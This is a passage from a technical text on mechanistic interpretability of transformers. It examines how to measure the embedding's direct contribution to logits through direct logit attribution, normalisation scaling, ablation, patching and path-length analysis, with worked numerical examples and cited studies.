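The net share divides a contribution by the logit difference. The absolute share divides its magnitude by the sum of all magnitudes, here 12.4 before the division by $\rho$. (The rounded absolute shares add up to 101%.)

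The net share is the right measure of how much of an observed score the embedding accounts for, and it doesn't depend on how finely one splits the other components. But it becomes misleading when the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If the MLP blocks' dot product were −10.0, the logit difference would be only 0.05, and the embedding's net share would be 600%, even though its contribution would still be 0.30.

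The absolute share always lies between 0 and 100%, so it suits comparisons of size between components, and between prompts whose totals differ a lot. It is also the share that matches the definition of concentration, which sums magnitudes. But it depends on how components are grouped, so it can't be interpreted without a list of the components used. If the heads' 9.0 consists of +12.0 from some heads and −3.0 from others, splitting them raises the sum of magnitudes to 18.4 and lowers the embedding's absolute share from 10% to 6.5%.

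The net share and the absolute share are related by the ratio of the magnitude of the signed sum to the sum of magnitudes. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining the predictions of a video model, uses this ratio to tell a low score caused by weak evidence from one caused by cancellation. In the example, the ratio is $8.0/12.4 = 0.65$. When the logit difference is positive, the net share of a positive term is its absolute share divided by this ratio. The choice between the two shares hardly matters when the ratio is close to 1, but the net share is useless when the ratio is close to 0.

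In some papers, it is unclear whether the total includes the embedding. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) studies small transformers trained on arithmetic and divides the correct token's logit between attention and MLP blocks. On one task, a model with several alternative MLPs per layer got about 60% of this logit from attention and 40% from the MLPs. These shares add up to about 100%, so either the embedding's contribution was negligible or the total excluded it. Using a single logit is also a problem, because adding the same constant to every token's logit would change these percentages without changing any prediction.

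### Fixed or recomputed scale

The terms add up because they all share one $\rho$. But $\rho$ depends on the embedding too. If $r$ is the sum of all block outputs and $d$ is the number of dimensions, the scale without the embedding is

$$\rho' = \sqrt{\rho^2-\frac{2\,x_0\cdot r+\lVert x_0\rVert^2}{d}}$$

In the example, removing the embedding leaves a dot product of 6.8. If the scale stays fixed at 4, the logit difference falls from 2.0 to 1.70, so the embedding's effect is 0.30. If the scale falls to 3.8, the logit difference is about 1.79 and the effect is 0.21. A 5% change in scale therefore makes the fixed-scale score overstate the effect by more than 40%.

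The embedding's measured contribution can also change sign. With the same fall in scale, removing an embedding that contributed less than 0.10 at the fixed scale would raise the logit difference, so the embedding would seem to hurt the right answer. Removing the embedding can also raise the scale, which happens when the blocks' output opposes the embedding strongly enough that $x_0\cdot r$ is below $-\lVert x_0\rVert^2/2$.

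Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The fixed-scale score divides up the logit difference that the model produced, while the recomputed score measures how much that difference would change if the embedding were removed from the final sum. The recomputed score needs only the vectors already collected for the fixed-scale score, so there is little reason not to report both, together with $\rho$ and $\rho'$.

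Most papers fix the normalisation scale, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) write out the embedding as a separate term but ignore normalisation altogether. This does little harm for their purpose, because they compare a head's contribution from the system's instructions with its contribution from the user's, and a common scale doesn't change which is larger. Editing the heads they picked this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system's instruction from 6.8% to 83.5% in one test. Showing that the embedding supplies, for example, 15% of a score requires more accuracy than finding which of two contributions is larger.

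*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the error most directly. For every head in GPT-2 small, the study compared the fixed-scale score with the true direct effect on the correct token's logit, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect size (95% confidence interval 30–66%). The discrepancy was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

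These figures are for heads, so the embedding's error could be smaller or larger. They are also for single logits, which may include a large offset that cancels in a logit difference. Because the discrepancy is proportional to the score that remains after the removal, the error for an answer pair may be lower than 49%. The result is still reason enough to recompute the scale before quoting a share.

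The rankings of contributions seem to depend less on how normalisation is handled than their sizes do. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* compared unnormalised scores for neurons in one MLP block with direct effects for which the normalisation was recomputed, and found that they differed mainly in magnitude. *Sparsity Moves Computation* avoids the problem by training its main models without normalisation. In versions trained with RMSNorm, the qualitative patterns remained but the differences between architectures shrank.

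The score can also account for changes in the normalisation instead of freezing it. Trędowicz and colleagues note that a contribution that only lengthens the residual stream leaves the normalised logit unchanged, yet the fixed-scale score still counts it. Changes to the stream affect the logit only through the part of the readout direction perpendicular to the stream. In their video model, the parallel part, which they had to remove, was 32–44% of the readout direction. However, the corrected direction at the final state is perpendicular to the stream, so the contributions of all components along it add up to zero. Trędowicz and colleagues instead average the gradient along the path by which each block changes the stream, which makes the blocks' contributions add up to the change in the logit. *IG-Lens* (2026) also integrates through the normalisation, to divide the change in a token's probability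 across layers.

Such methods suit blocks better than the embedding. The path starts at the embedding, so the embedding's share is the score it would have alone, divided by its own scale. In the example, if the embedding's root mean square is 0.6, its share is $1.2/0.6 = 2.0$. This equals the entire logit difference, so the scores of the heads and MLP blocks must sum to zero. The fixed-scale score is less faithful to the normalisation but easier to interpret here.

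### The tuned-lens check

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) look for heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer does not appear there word for word. They score each head by the dot product of its output with the answer's unembedding vector. This replaces the exact sensitivity of the final normalisation with the identity, so it drops both $\rho$ and the gain $\gamma$. Dropping $\gamma$ can change the ranking of heads on a single prompt because the gain differs between dimensions, but dropping $\rho$ can't. They test their scores against a method that accounts for more than normalisation.

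Gema and colleagues list three sources of error: the normalisation, later attention heads that amplify or cancel what a head wrote, and later MLP blocks that transform it. A tuned lens can partly correct the first two. For each layer, it learns a linear map plus a constant, trained so that unembedding the mapped residual stream approximates the model's real prediction. They passed each head's output through its layer's map before scoring it. In Gemma-3-27B, the high scores stayed in layers 35–60, and only two heads from layer 11 joined the top group. But the two sets of scores differed in size by a factor of about 100, so the check supports the location of the important heads but does not validate any percentage.

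A tuned lens would be a bad correction for the embedding's score, because its map for the earliest layer approximates what all the later blocks usually do to the embedding. In Chang and Bergen's control on Pythia 1B, a single learned linear map turned the direct path from a poor bigram predictor into a good one. A lens-corrected score would attribute much of the later blocks' processing to the direct path.

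Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time, which takes later MLP blocks into account. Patching a head means copying its output from a normal run into a run on a prompt without the relevant fact, then measuring how much of the answer returns. The top ten heads by this measure were again mostly in the upper layers, but only two of them in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the top ten by direct score. In Gemma-3-12B, several heads in the first layer had high direct scores but did not stand out under patching. Gema and colleagues could not tell whether later blocks had cancelled these heads' output or other heads had made up for the loss of any single one. The embedding enters the stream even earlier, so its direct score may also misrepresent its effect on the answer.

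### When later blocks cancel the embedding

The 2023 paper *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* shows that a high score can be misleading. It studies GELU-4L, a small transformer in which later heads erase what a first-layer head has written to the residual stream. The effects of writing and erasing on the logit difference were correlated and offset each other, but the first-layer head still had high direct scores on several prompts. Its scores stayed much the same when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text in 300 random samples. They concluded that the head made no direct contribution to the predictions.

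The insensitivity to the input is weak evidence by itself, since a head that always pushes towards the same token still changes the logits. The high score is misleading because of the erasure. Later blocks can also erase the embedding, and the evidence on how much of it they erase has to be considered separately.

In the worked example, suppose that −0.9 of the MLP blocks' −2.2 comes from a negative copy of the embedding. The embedding and its negative copy together contribute $1.2-0.9=0.3$ before scaling, or 0.075 to the logit difference after scaling. Counting the copy reduces the embedding's share from 15% to under 4%.

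Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. Cutting only the direct edge would remove the full 1.2 and leave the MLP blocks' −0.9 in place, so the higher percentage describes the edge itself. The lower one is closer to the embedding's net effect after the model's correction. A large drop after cutting the direct edge could even occur because the MLP blocks are still offsetting a contribution that is no longer there. Direct scores can't reveal this because they attribute the −0.9 to the MLP blocks without showing what caused it.

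### Direct credit and credit to the source

Direct attribution credits each piece of the answer entirely to the component that wrote it to the final stream, so the embedding's effects through input edges count towards heads and MLP blocks. The label task shows how much this can leave out. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the original answer lost 7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B. Only the embeddings of the label tokens had changed in the input. None of those tokens was in the last position, so the direct path's dot product did not change.

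The same gap appears between heads. Gao and Gao took prompts whose answers differed by 1.80 nats and copied the outputs of twenty label-reading heads from one prompt to the other. This transferred 1.08 nats of the difference. When they also kept the inputs of the late heads and MLP blocks at their original values, it transferred only 0.39 nats. About two-thirds of these heads' effect therefore went through later components, and direct attribution would assign that share to those components.

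In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny two-layer transformer to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. In models trained on an even mix of both tasks, direct attribution gave most of the credit to the second attention block. Patching showed that the information about which symbol to copy reached this block through its keys. Direct attribution could not have shown this, because it measures only the block's output.

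*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits a head's contribution by the position the head read from, which partly recovers where the contribution came from. The split can show, for instance, that a head took its contribution from the last position. But that contribution still belongs to an output edge, and in later layers the vector at the last position also contains information from other tokens.

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, go further and distinguish a component's direct importance from its total importance. They start with direct scores and work backwards from the last layer. Each earlier component receives part of every later component's importance, in proportion to how much of the later component's relevant input it supplied. In the worked example, suppose that the embedding supplies 20% of the relevant input to the heads and 60% of that to the MLP blocks. Ignoring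 longer chains, its total is

$$0.30 + 0.20\times 2.25 + 0.60\times(-0.55) = 0.42$$

Only 0.30 of this comes through the direct path. Saurez and colleagues ignore normalisation and effects from earlier positions, so their procedure would still miss the label tokens in Gao and Gao's task. They also score the difference between two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Both prompts end in the same token, so the embedding's direct score is always zero, however strongly the embedding favours one of the answers.

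Such totals can't serve as shares of the logit difference, because the 0.45 that passes from the embedding to the heads is already counted in the heads' 2.25. Tracing credit all the way back through every position would assign nearly all of it to the embeddings, since every block computes its output from them and from fixed weights. That would be true of any transformer on any task, so it would provide no information about the direct edge.

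## Cutting the direct path and running it alone

Direct logit attribution divides up a score that the model has already produced. Ablation changes the computation and measures a new score, so it also works for accuracy, loss and other scores that don't split into one term per component. For the direct edge, it takes one ordinary run of the model and a short calculation at the end:

1. Run the model on the prompt as usual, so that every block receives the embedding. Save the last token's embedding $x_0$ and the final residual stream $x_{\text{final}}$ at that position.
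2. Subtract $x_0$ from $x_{\text{final}}$ and add a replacement vector $r$.
3. Normalise the result, computing the scale afresh, and multiply by the unembedding matrix.
4. Compute the task score from the new logits and subtract the original score.

$$\text{logits}_{\text{cut}} = \text{Norm}\big(x_{\text{final}} - x_0 + r\big)\,W_U$$

The cut doesn't change any block's input, so no block has to run again. A researcher can save the two vectors once and then try many replacements with little extra compute. In GPT-2, $x_0$ includes the position vector, so testing the token's contribution alone requires subtracting only the token embedding.

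### Direct, indirect and total effects

This ablation measures the embedding's direct effect. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, distinguish three effects of an attention head. For the direct effect, they let the model run normally and swap the head's output for an ablated one at the very end. For the indirect effect, they ablate the output during the run and restore the original at the end, so the change reaches the logits only through later components. For the total effect, they ablate the output and never restore it. The same three interventions work for the embedding:

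| Intervention | What the blocks receive | What the final sum contains | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the direct edge | original | replacement | direct |
| Replace the embedding, restore it at the end | replacement | original | indirect |
| Replace the embedding everywhere | replacement | replacement | total |

The total effect of replacing embeddings, like credit traced back through every position, reveals almost nothing about the direct path. If we replaced every token's embedding with zeros, GPT-2's predictions would depend only on position. Replacing only the last token's embedding does less damage, since heads can still read the earlier positions. But the queries at the last position would no longer reflect the token there, so the heads might attend to the wrong places.

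The deletion by McDougall and colleagues falls between these cases. They removed the embedding just after GPT-2 small's first MLP block, which cut the direct edge and 407 of the model's 444 input edges, leaving only the 37 in the first layer.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that only components at the position of the prediction can have a direct effect, so the names in an IOI prompt have none, even though their total effect is large. The paper is about self-repair, in which later blocks make up for an ablated one. Self-repair makes total effects harder to measure, but it can't occur when a researcher cuts only the direct edge, because no block comes after the cut.

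Gould and colleagues applied the three ablations to a head in the thirteenth layer of Pythia-1.4B. This successor head promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They took 128 random stretches of text, found the predictions whose loss rose when they ablated the head, and calculated how much of the total rise fell on each kind of prediction. With outputs from randomly chosen text as the replacement, they got these shares:

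| Kind of prediction | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item in a sequence | 33% | 5.8% | 30% |
| Acronym | 11% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Later item in a sequence | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Copy of an earlier token | 11% | 8% | 6.2% |

Gould and colleagues take the low indirect share in the first row as some evidence that the head's effects through later components matter little for succession. That seems reasonable, but each share is a fraction of its own column's total, so the shares don't show which effect is larger. The last row also shows that the effects don't add up. If they did, and all three columns covered the same predictions, the total share would lie between the direct and indirect shares, but for copying it is below both.

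### What to put in place of the embedding

A replacement can do two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so later components treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's loss is an average over constants that each do at least as much damage as the best one. For the median head or MLP block on IOI, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the mean output, and 17.7% as much as outputs on random other prompts,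 so most of the damage measured with these older methods came from spoofing.

The direct edge is less vulnerable to this problem. No block reads the replacement, so it can't confuse later processing. It only adds its own logits, $rW_U$, and changes the scale. In the earlier worked example, the embedding's dot product with the readout direction was 1.2, the blocks' outputs added 6.8, and the scale was 4. If the scale stays fixed for simplicity, the choice of replacement has these effects:

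| Replacement | Dot product | New logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.70 | −0.30 |
| Average embedding in ordinary text | 0.8 | 1.90 | −0.10 |
| Embedding of a different last token | −0.4 | 1.60 | −0.40 |
| Embedding of the same last token | 1.2 | 2.00 | 0 |

Replacing the embedding on the direct path with zero is the natural way to measure everything that the path adds. Part of that may have little to do with the current token, because embeddings can share a component that favours frequent words after any token. Replacing the embedding with the average embedding in ordinary text keeps this component and removes only what distinguishes the current token from a typical one. Reporting both results takes little extra work and separates the two contributions.

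Replacing the direct path's embedding with embeddings from random other prompts adds little to replacing it with their mean. At a fixed scale, the logits are linear in the replacement, so both methods change the average logit difference by the same amount. The average loss with random embeddings is at least as high as with their mean, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. Convexity also makes the optimal constant replacement easy to find at a fixed scale, because gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

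When evaluating circuits, however, Li and Janson learn one constant per component and use it on all of that component's ablated edges. If a circuit leaves out the direct edge and some input edges, those edges all carry the same constant, which may be a poor choice for the direct edge.

### Prompts that end in the same token

Circuit studies often use patching, with the replacement taken from a similar prompt that has a different answer. This fails completely for the direct edge if both prompts end in the same token. Suppose that both end in token $t$ at position $n$. With $E_t$ for the token's embedding and $P_n$ for the position vector, the direct edge carries

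$$x_0 = E_t + P_n = x_0'$$

in both prompts. Patching sets $r = x_0'$, so

$$x_{\text{final}} - x_0 + r = x_{\text{final}}$$

Every logit stays the same, and so does every metric computed from the logits, so the edge's score is exactly zero for any model, weights and task. Ablating other edges at the same time makes no difference, because none of them affects the embedding. In models without position vectors, the score is zero even if the prompts differ in length. In GPT-2, a difference in length would give a nonzero score, but only because of the position vectors.

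Both of Li and Janson's test tasks have this problem. For IOI, they replace the names in the prompt with other random names, which leaves the last token, "to", unchanged. For the task of completing "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", they change the first year to one ending in "01", and the last token is still "18".

Search methods that use such pairs can't find the direct edge:

- ACDC drops the edge at any positive threshold, because ablating it changes nothing.
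- Gradient-based scores multiply a gradient by the difference $x_0' - x_0$, which is zero.
- Li and Janson's own search method blends the original and replacement signals in learned proportions. Every blend of two identical vectors is the same vector, so the only pressure on the edge comes from the penalty on circuit size, which favours leaving it out.

A circuit without the direct edge then still gets the full benefit of the direct path. Li and Janson found an IOI circuit of 385 edges whose predictions stayed close to the full model's, with a divergence of 0.220. In this test the embedding of "to" reached the unembedding unchanged, whether or not the direct edge was among the 385. (The zero score also affects concentration figures.)

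Other replacements can fail in the same way. If every prompt in a task ends in the same token, the mean over the task's prompts is that token's embedding, and so is a draw from any of them (again apart from position). The optimal constant can equal the embedding too, in which case the measured damage is zero. That is the right answer to Li and Janson's question of how well the model could do without information from the component, because an edge that carries the same vector on every prompt provides no information about which prompt it is. But the edge can still push the logits towards one answer, and only replacing its vector with zero or an average from other text will reveal that.

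In subject-verb agreement, the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Consider the prompts "The keys" and "The key", each scored by the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The noun comes last, so the direct edge carries different vectors in the two prompts. Suppose the dot product with the readout direction is 1.5 for "keys" and −0.9 for "key", and the scale is 3. Patching the embedding of "key" into the first prompt along this edge lowers the score by $2.4/3 = 0.8$.

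If the prompts are extended to "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", the grammatical rule is the same, but both prompts end in "cabinet", so the direct edge's score is zero. If the dot product for "cabinet" is −1.2, the path still shifts the score by −0.4 in both prompts. That shift helps when the right verb is "is" and hurts when it is "are". Someone who tested only the longer prompts could wrongly conclude that the direct path has no influence on the choice of verb.

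The same applies to IOI. Suppose the direct path raises "John" over "Mary" by 0.3 after "to". Patching gives a score of zero, and the average effect of zero ablation is also about zero if each name is right equally often. On single prompts, though, the path can change the answer. Removing it would widen a correct 0.2 lead for "Mary" to 0.5, but would flip the answer to "Mary" on a prompt where "John" leads by 0.2. A direct-edge score of exactly zero is therefore a reason to check whether the prompts end in the same token before interpreting the score.

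### Running the direct path alone

The opposite test keeps the embedding in the final sum and removes everything that the blocks wrote:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{alone}} = \text{Norm}(x_0)\,W_U$$

Removing the blocks entirely gives the same final sum as cutting only their output edges. The choice of scale, however, changes the result. In the worked example, the embedding contributes 0.30 at the full model's scale but 2.0 at its own. Accuracy is unaffected because scaling all logits by the same positive factor doesn't change their order. For a logit difference or a loss, it is better to use the full model's scale or to report results at both scales.

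On IOI, the direct path's accuracy can be predicted without running it. The path has no information about which name is correct, so if every prompt has a counterpart with the names swapped, its accuracy in choosing between the two is exactly 50%. This low score comes from the task's design and would be the same for any transformer.

Succession is a fairer test, because the current token often determines the answer. A table could in principle store that "February" comes after "January". Gould and colleagues gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B prompts that called for the next item, and used a tuned lens to read out a prediction just after the first MLP block. The prediction was the next item less than 1% of the time. It was usually an ordinary bigram, such as "time" after "first" or "morning" after "Sunday". The test included the first MLP block and a learned linear map, which the direct path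 lacks, so the failure is good evidence that these models need later components for succession.

When Chang and Bergen ablated the bigram subnetwork, they left the direct path intact, but the model's text still collapsed. An intact direct path is evidently not enough to preserve the bigram predictions without the subnetwork's weights.

The direct path can fail when run alone and still contribute to the full model's performance. If it adds 0.3 to the right answer's logit, that may be too little to raise the answer above the rest of the vocabulary, but enough to decide between two close candidates that the blocks have already promoted. A thorough study should both cut the path and run it alone, because the two tests measure different things.

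### Measuring the loss by path length

Between the direct path alone and the full model are versions that allow paths through one head, then through two, and so on. Elhage and colleagues devised a way to measure the loss of each version in a transformer that has attention blocks but no MLP blocks. Let $X_0$ hold the embeddings, with one row per position. Let $A_h$ be the attention weights of head $h$, and $W_h$ the matrix that it applies to whatever it moves. With normalisation left aside, the logits of a two-layer model are

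$$\Big(X_0 + \sum_{h} A_h X_0 W_h + \sum_{g,h} A_h A_g X_0 W_g W_h\Big)W_U$$

The first term is the direct path, and the second contains the paths through a single head. The third contains the paths through two heads, where a second-layer head $h$ moves what a first-layer head $g$ has written. Computing each pair separately would soon become impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The procedure instead handles all paths of the same length in one run:

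1. Run the model normally and save the attention weights of every head.
2. Run it again with the saved weights. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss, which is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it with the saved weights again, and add to the stream the outputs saved in step 2. Save each head's new output and record the loss.
4. Repeat with the outputs saved in the previous run until the paths reach the full depth of the model.

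In step 2, every head reads a stream that contains only embeddings, so the saved outputs are exactly the single-head terms. In step 3, each head reads the embeddings plus those terms, so its new output also includes the two-head terms. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of allowing longer paths. Measuring the drop for the direct path requires a separate baseline. A uniform prediction over 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, but much of the direct path's improvement on that would come from word frequencies, which a prediction that ignores the input could also capture.

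Elhage and colleagues found that pairs of heads had a "pretty small marginal effect" on the loss in their two-layer model. They concluded that the direct path and single heads matter more for understanding this model, and that the second-layer heads deserve the most attention among single heads. They added that pairs may be much more important in larger models.

Because the procedure uses saved attention weights, it measures only the effect of the information heads move, not how earlier heads affect where later heads attend. For example, some second-layer heads in this model find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They can do this only because a first-layer head has marked each position with the token before it. The saved weights preserve the benefit of this marking, but the procedure attributes that benefit to the second-layer heads.

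The drop for the direct path also leaves out part of the model's bigram knowledge. A head that attends to the current position computes a function of the current token too, but the procedure counts it among the single heads. The same loop of runs is still possible in a model with MLP blocks, but it no longer isolates separate terms because those blocks are nonlinear.

### Why the order of removal matters

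The procedure always adds the direct path first. With a different order, it could get much less credit. In the three-word example, "Obama" followed "Barack" 27 times and "said" followed it twice. Suppose again that the direct path adds 0.6 to the log-odds of "Obama" over "said" and that an MLP block adds 2.0. For a choice between these two words, the losses are:

| Parts present | Log-odds | Loss in nats |
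|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.693 |
| Direct path | 0.6 | 0.479 |
| MLP block | 2.0 | 0.265 |
| Both | 2.6 | 0.251 |

The direct path lowers the loss by 0.214 nats (48% of the total improvement) when it is added first, but by only 0.014 nats (3%) when it is added after the MLP block. Its share of the log-odds is 23% in either order. Its share of the loss improvement depends on the order because the loss flattens out as the prediction improves, so a part lowers the loss more when it is added first.

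Cutting the direct edge in a full model measures what the direct path adds when all the other paths are already present, while running it alone measures what it adds when none of them are. Two studies of the same model could therefore correctly report 3% using the first method and 48% using the second.

Shapley values are a compromise that averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. Li and Janson note that this averaging works with any kind of ablation. Two parts can be added in only two orders, so the direct path's value is $(0.214+0.014)/2 = 0.114$ nats, or 26%. Grouping all blocks into one part keeps the calculation this simple for a large model. But the average doesn't show that removing the direct path barely hurts performance, so the two separate figures are more informative.

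Effects also fail to add up if later blocks partly erase the embedding by writing a negative copy of it. The direct path then looks strong when it runs alone, because nothing cancels it, and neither cutting it nor running it alone gives the net effect of the embedding and its negative copy. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* found this kind of erasure for one head's output.

### Which terms a sorting transformer needs at the end

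Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, removed terms from the residual stream of small trained models one at a time. Each model has two layers with one attention head each and no position vectors. It receives a list of 16 or 32 different numbers and outputs them in ascending order, so at each step it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. The final residual stream has five terms:

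$$x_{\text{final}} = e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2$$

Here $e$ is the current number's embedding, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the outputs of the attention blocks, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the outputs of the MLP blocks. Of 40 trained models, 17 needed the second attention block to sort correctly, and Gatmiry and colleagues ran their removal experiments on those 17. They measured how often each model's top prediction stayed the same after each removal, using 500 random lists per model.

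| Term removed | When | Models in which most predictions survived | Agreement in those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | after the first MLP block had read it | 17 of 17 | at least 98.5%, mean 99.9% |
| $m_1$ | just before the final normalisation | 12 of 17 | at least 91%, mean 97.6% |

In the other five models, four of which had the largest vocabulary (1,024 numbers), removing $m_1$ left only 2–47% of predictions unchanged. Only the removal of $m_1$ cuts a single output edge. Removing $a_1$ is more drastic because it also cuts the edges from the first attention block to everything in the second layer.

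Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that 12 of the models need only $e + a_2 + m_2$ at the end, but their experiments only partly support this. They removed $a_1$ and $m_1$ in separate tests, so the final sum always contained one of the two. They never cut the direct edge, so the sum also always contained $e$, and the results don't show whether the models need the embedding at that point.

In a separate experiment, they cut another of the embedding's routes by giving the second attention block only $m_1$ as input, without $e$ or $a_1$. Fifteen models met a stricter definition of needing this block, and they excluded two of those that behaved differently. In the remaining 13, sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05%. The second attention block in those models can therefore do without the input edges from the embedding, much as later parts of GPT-2 small often rely on the first MLP block's output.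 The experiment did not test the direct edge from embedding to unembedding, which was intact throughout.

The direct path could plausibly help these models. The next number is always larger than the current one, by about 7.6 on average with 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 128. A bigram table that favours slightly larger numbers would therefore be useful, although it couldn't identify which number is in the list. Testing whether the direct path helps would require only one more subtraction, of $e$ just before the final normalisation.

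A route's importance can depend on the gap between consecutive numbers, so a test that cuts the direct path or runs it alone should report results separately for small and large gaps. An average over all gaps would hide the difference. When Gatmiry and colleagues redirected the first attention block's attention only along routes that bypass the second, they could often change the prediction if the next number was 1 higher, but almost never if it was 20 higher.

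## How much of the embedding survives to the last layer

Cutting the direct path only matters if the embedding still affects the final sum. In a standard transformer, $x_{\text{final}}$ always contains $x_0$ with a coefficient of exactly one, but blocks can add vectors that cancel it, or add so much other material that it barely affects the stream's direction. One reason to expect this is that space in the residual stream is scarce.

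### Residual bandwidth

Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth. A signal written along some direction takes up room that later blocks could use until another block removes it. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, or 48 for each of the stream's 768 dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are typically 100 neurons per dimension in the earlier layers and another 100 in the later ones. There are far too many neurons for each to have its own dimension, so their signals have to overlap.

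Elhage and colleagues also examined how much of this space the embeddings occupy, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In wide models, both the embeddings and the unembedding vectors were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for the blocks. When they ran PCA on both sets together, some directions were shared and others were used by only one set. They report these results in a footnote without figures. The direct path can work only through the shared directions, because any part of an embedding that is perpendicular to every unembedding vector adds nothing to any logit.

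Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components free up space in the residual stream by deleting information. Some neurons had output weights that pointed almost opposite to their input weights. If the stream has a value of 3 along a direction, such a neuron can read the 3 and write −3, leaving zero. Some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and wrote back roughly the negative of what they read. Such a head could remove the current token's embedding, but we can't tell from the weights whether it removes the embedding or something an earlier block wrote. Elhage and colleagues add that these components may delete information only in certain contexts.

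### Decodable, large and used

A claim that a model keeps or loses the embedding can refer to three quantities: how well the input token can be decoded from the late residual stream, how large the embedding is relative to that stream, and how much the embedding contributes to the logits through the unembedding.

To measure decodability, one trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the input token from the residual stream at its position. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained one for each layer of several Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two text-embedding models. With $h_l$ as the stream after layer $l$, the probe computes

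$$z_l = W_l h_l + b_l$$

and scores each token by the cosine similarity between $z_l$ and that token's embedding. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network. It partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end.

The recovery is a reason not to treat decodability as a measure of the direct path. The original embedding stays in the sum, but a probe can't distinguish it from copies of the token's identity that blocks have written, such as the one the first MLP block writes in GPT-2 small. In one control, *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) removed the direction of the input token's embedding from the stream, but it cautions that information about the token can remain in other directions.

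The result also depends on the decoder. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) matched each hidden state to the closest embedding, without any training, and found that from about layer 8 the states no longer resembled their input embeddings. Unlike a trained probe, a nearest-neighbour search can't undo a rotation of the space, such as the one towards the next token in the first layer.

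Relative size is simply $\lVert x_0\rVert / \lVert x_{\text{final}}\rVert$, and it needs no training. The third quantity, how much the unembedding reads, is the embedding's term in direct logit attribution. For a model with RMSNorm, where $\rho = \lVert x_{\text{final}}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, the term can be rewritten to show how it depends on relative size:

$$\frac{w\cdot x_0}{\rho} = \sqrt{d}\;\lVert w\rVert\;\cos(w, x_0)\;\frac{\lVert x_0\rVert}{\lVert x_{\text{final}}\rVert}$$

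A small embedding can still affect the prediction. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, suppose the embedding has 1% of the final stream's length, the readout direction $w$ has length 5, and the cosine between $w$ and the embedding is 0.3. The embedding then adds $\sqrt{4096} \times 5 \times 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.96$ to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 2.6. If the cosine is zero, the embedding adds nothing, however large it is.

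All three quantities can differ even in a two-dimensional stream. In each row below, the last token is either A or B, and the readout direction is (0, 1).

| Embedding of A; of B | Sum of block outputs with A; with B | Can a probe tell A from B at the end? | Relative size | Dot product with readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0); (−3, 0) | (0, 4); (0, 4) | yes | 0.60 | 0; 0 |
| (0, 0.5); (0, −0.5) | (10, 0); (10, 0) | yes | 0.05 | 0.5; −0.5 |
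| (0, 3); (0, −3) | (4, −3); (4, 3) | no | 0.75 | 3; −3 |

In the first row, the embedding is large and easy to decode, but it has no effect on the unembedding's output for this pair of answers. In the second, it is tiny but does affect the answer. In the third, the blocks have cancelled it, so the final stream is (4, 0) for both tokens and no probe could distinguish them. The direct path still gets its highest score in the third row, because the cancelling vector is counted as part of the blocks' contribution.

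In Chang and Bergen's control, Pythia 1B comes close to matching the first row because its embeddings contain much more bigram information than its unembedding extracts from them.

### Growth and erasure

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth. If a block adds output $f$ to a stream $h$, the new length follows from

$$\lVert h+f\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,h\cdot f + \lVert f\rVert^2$$

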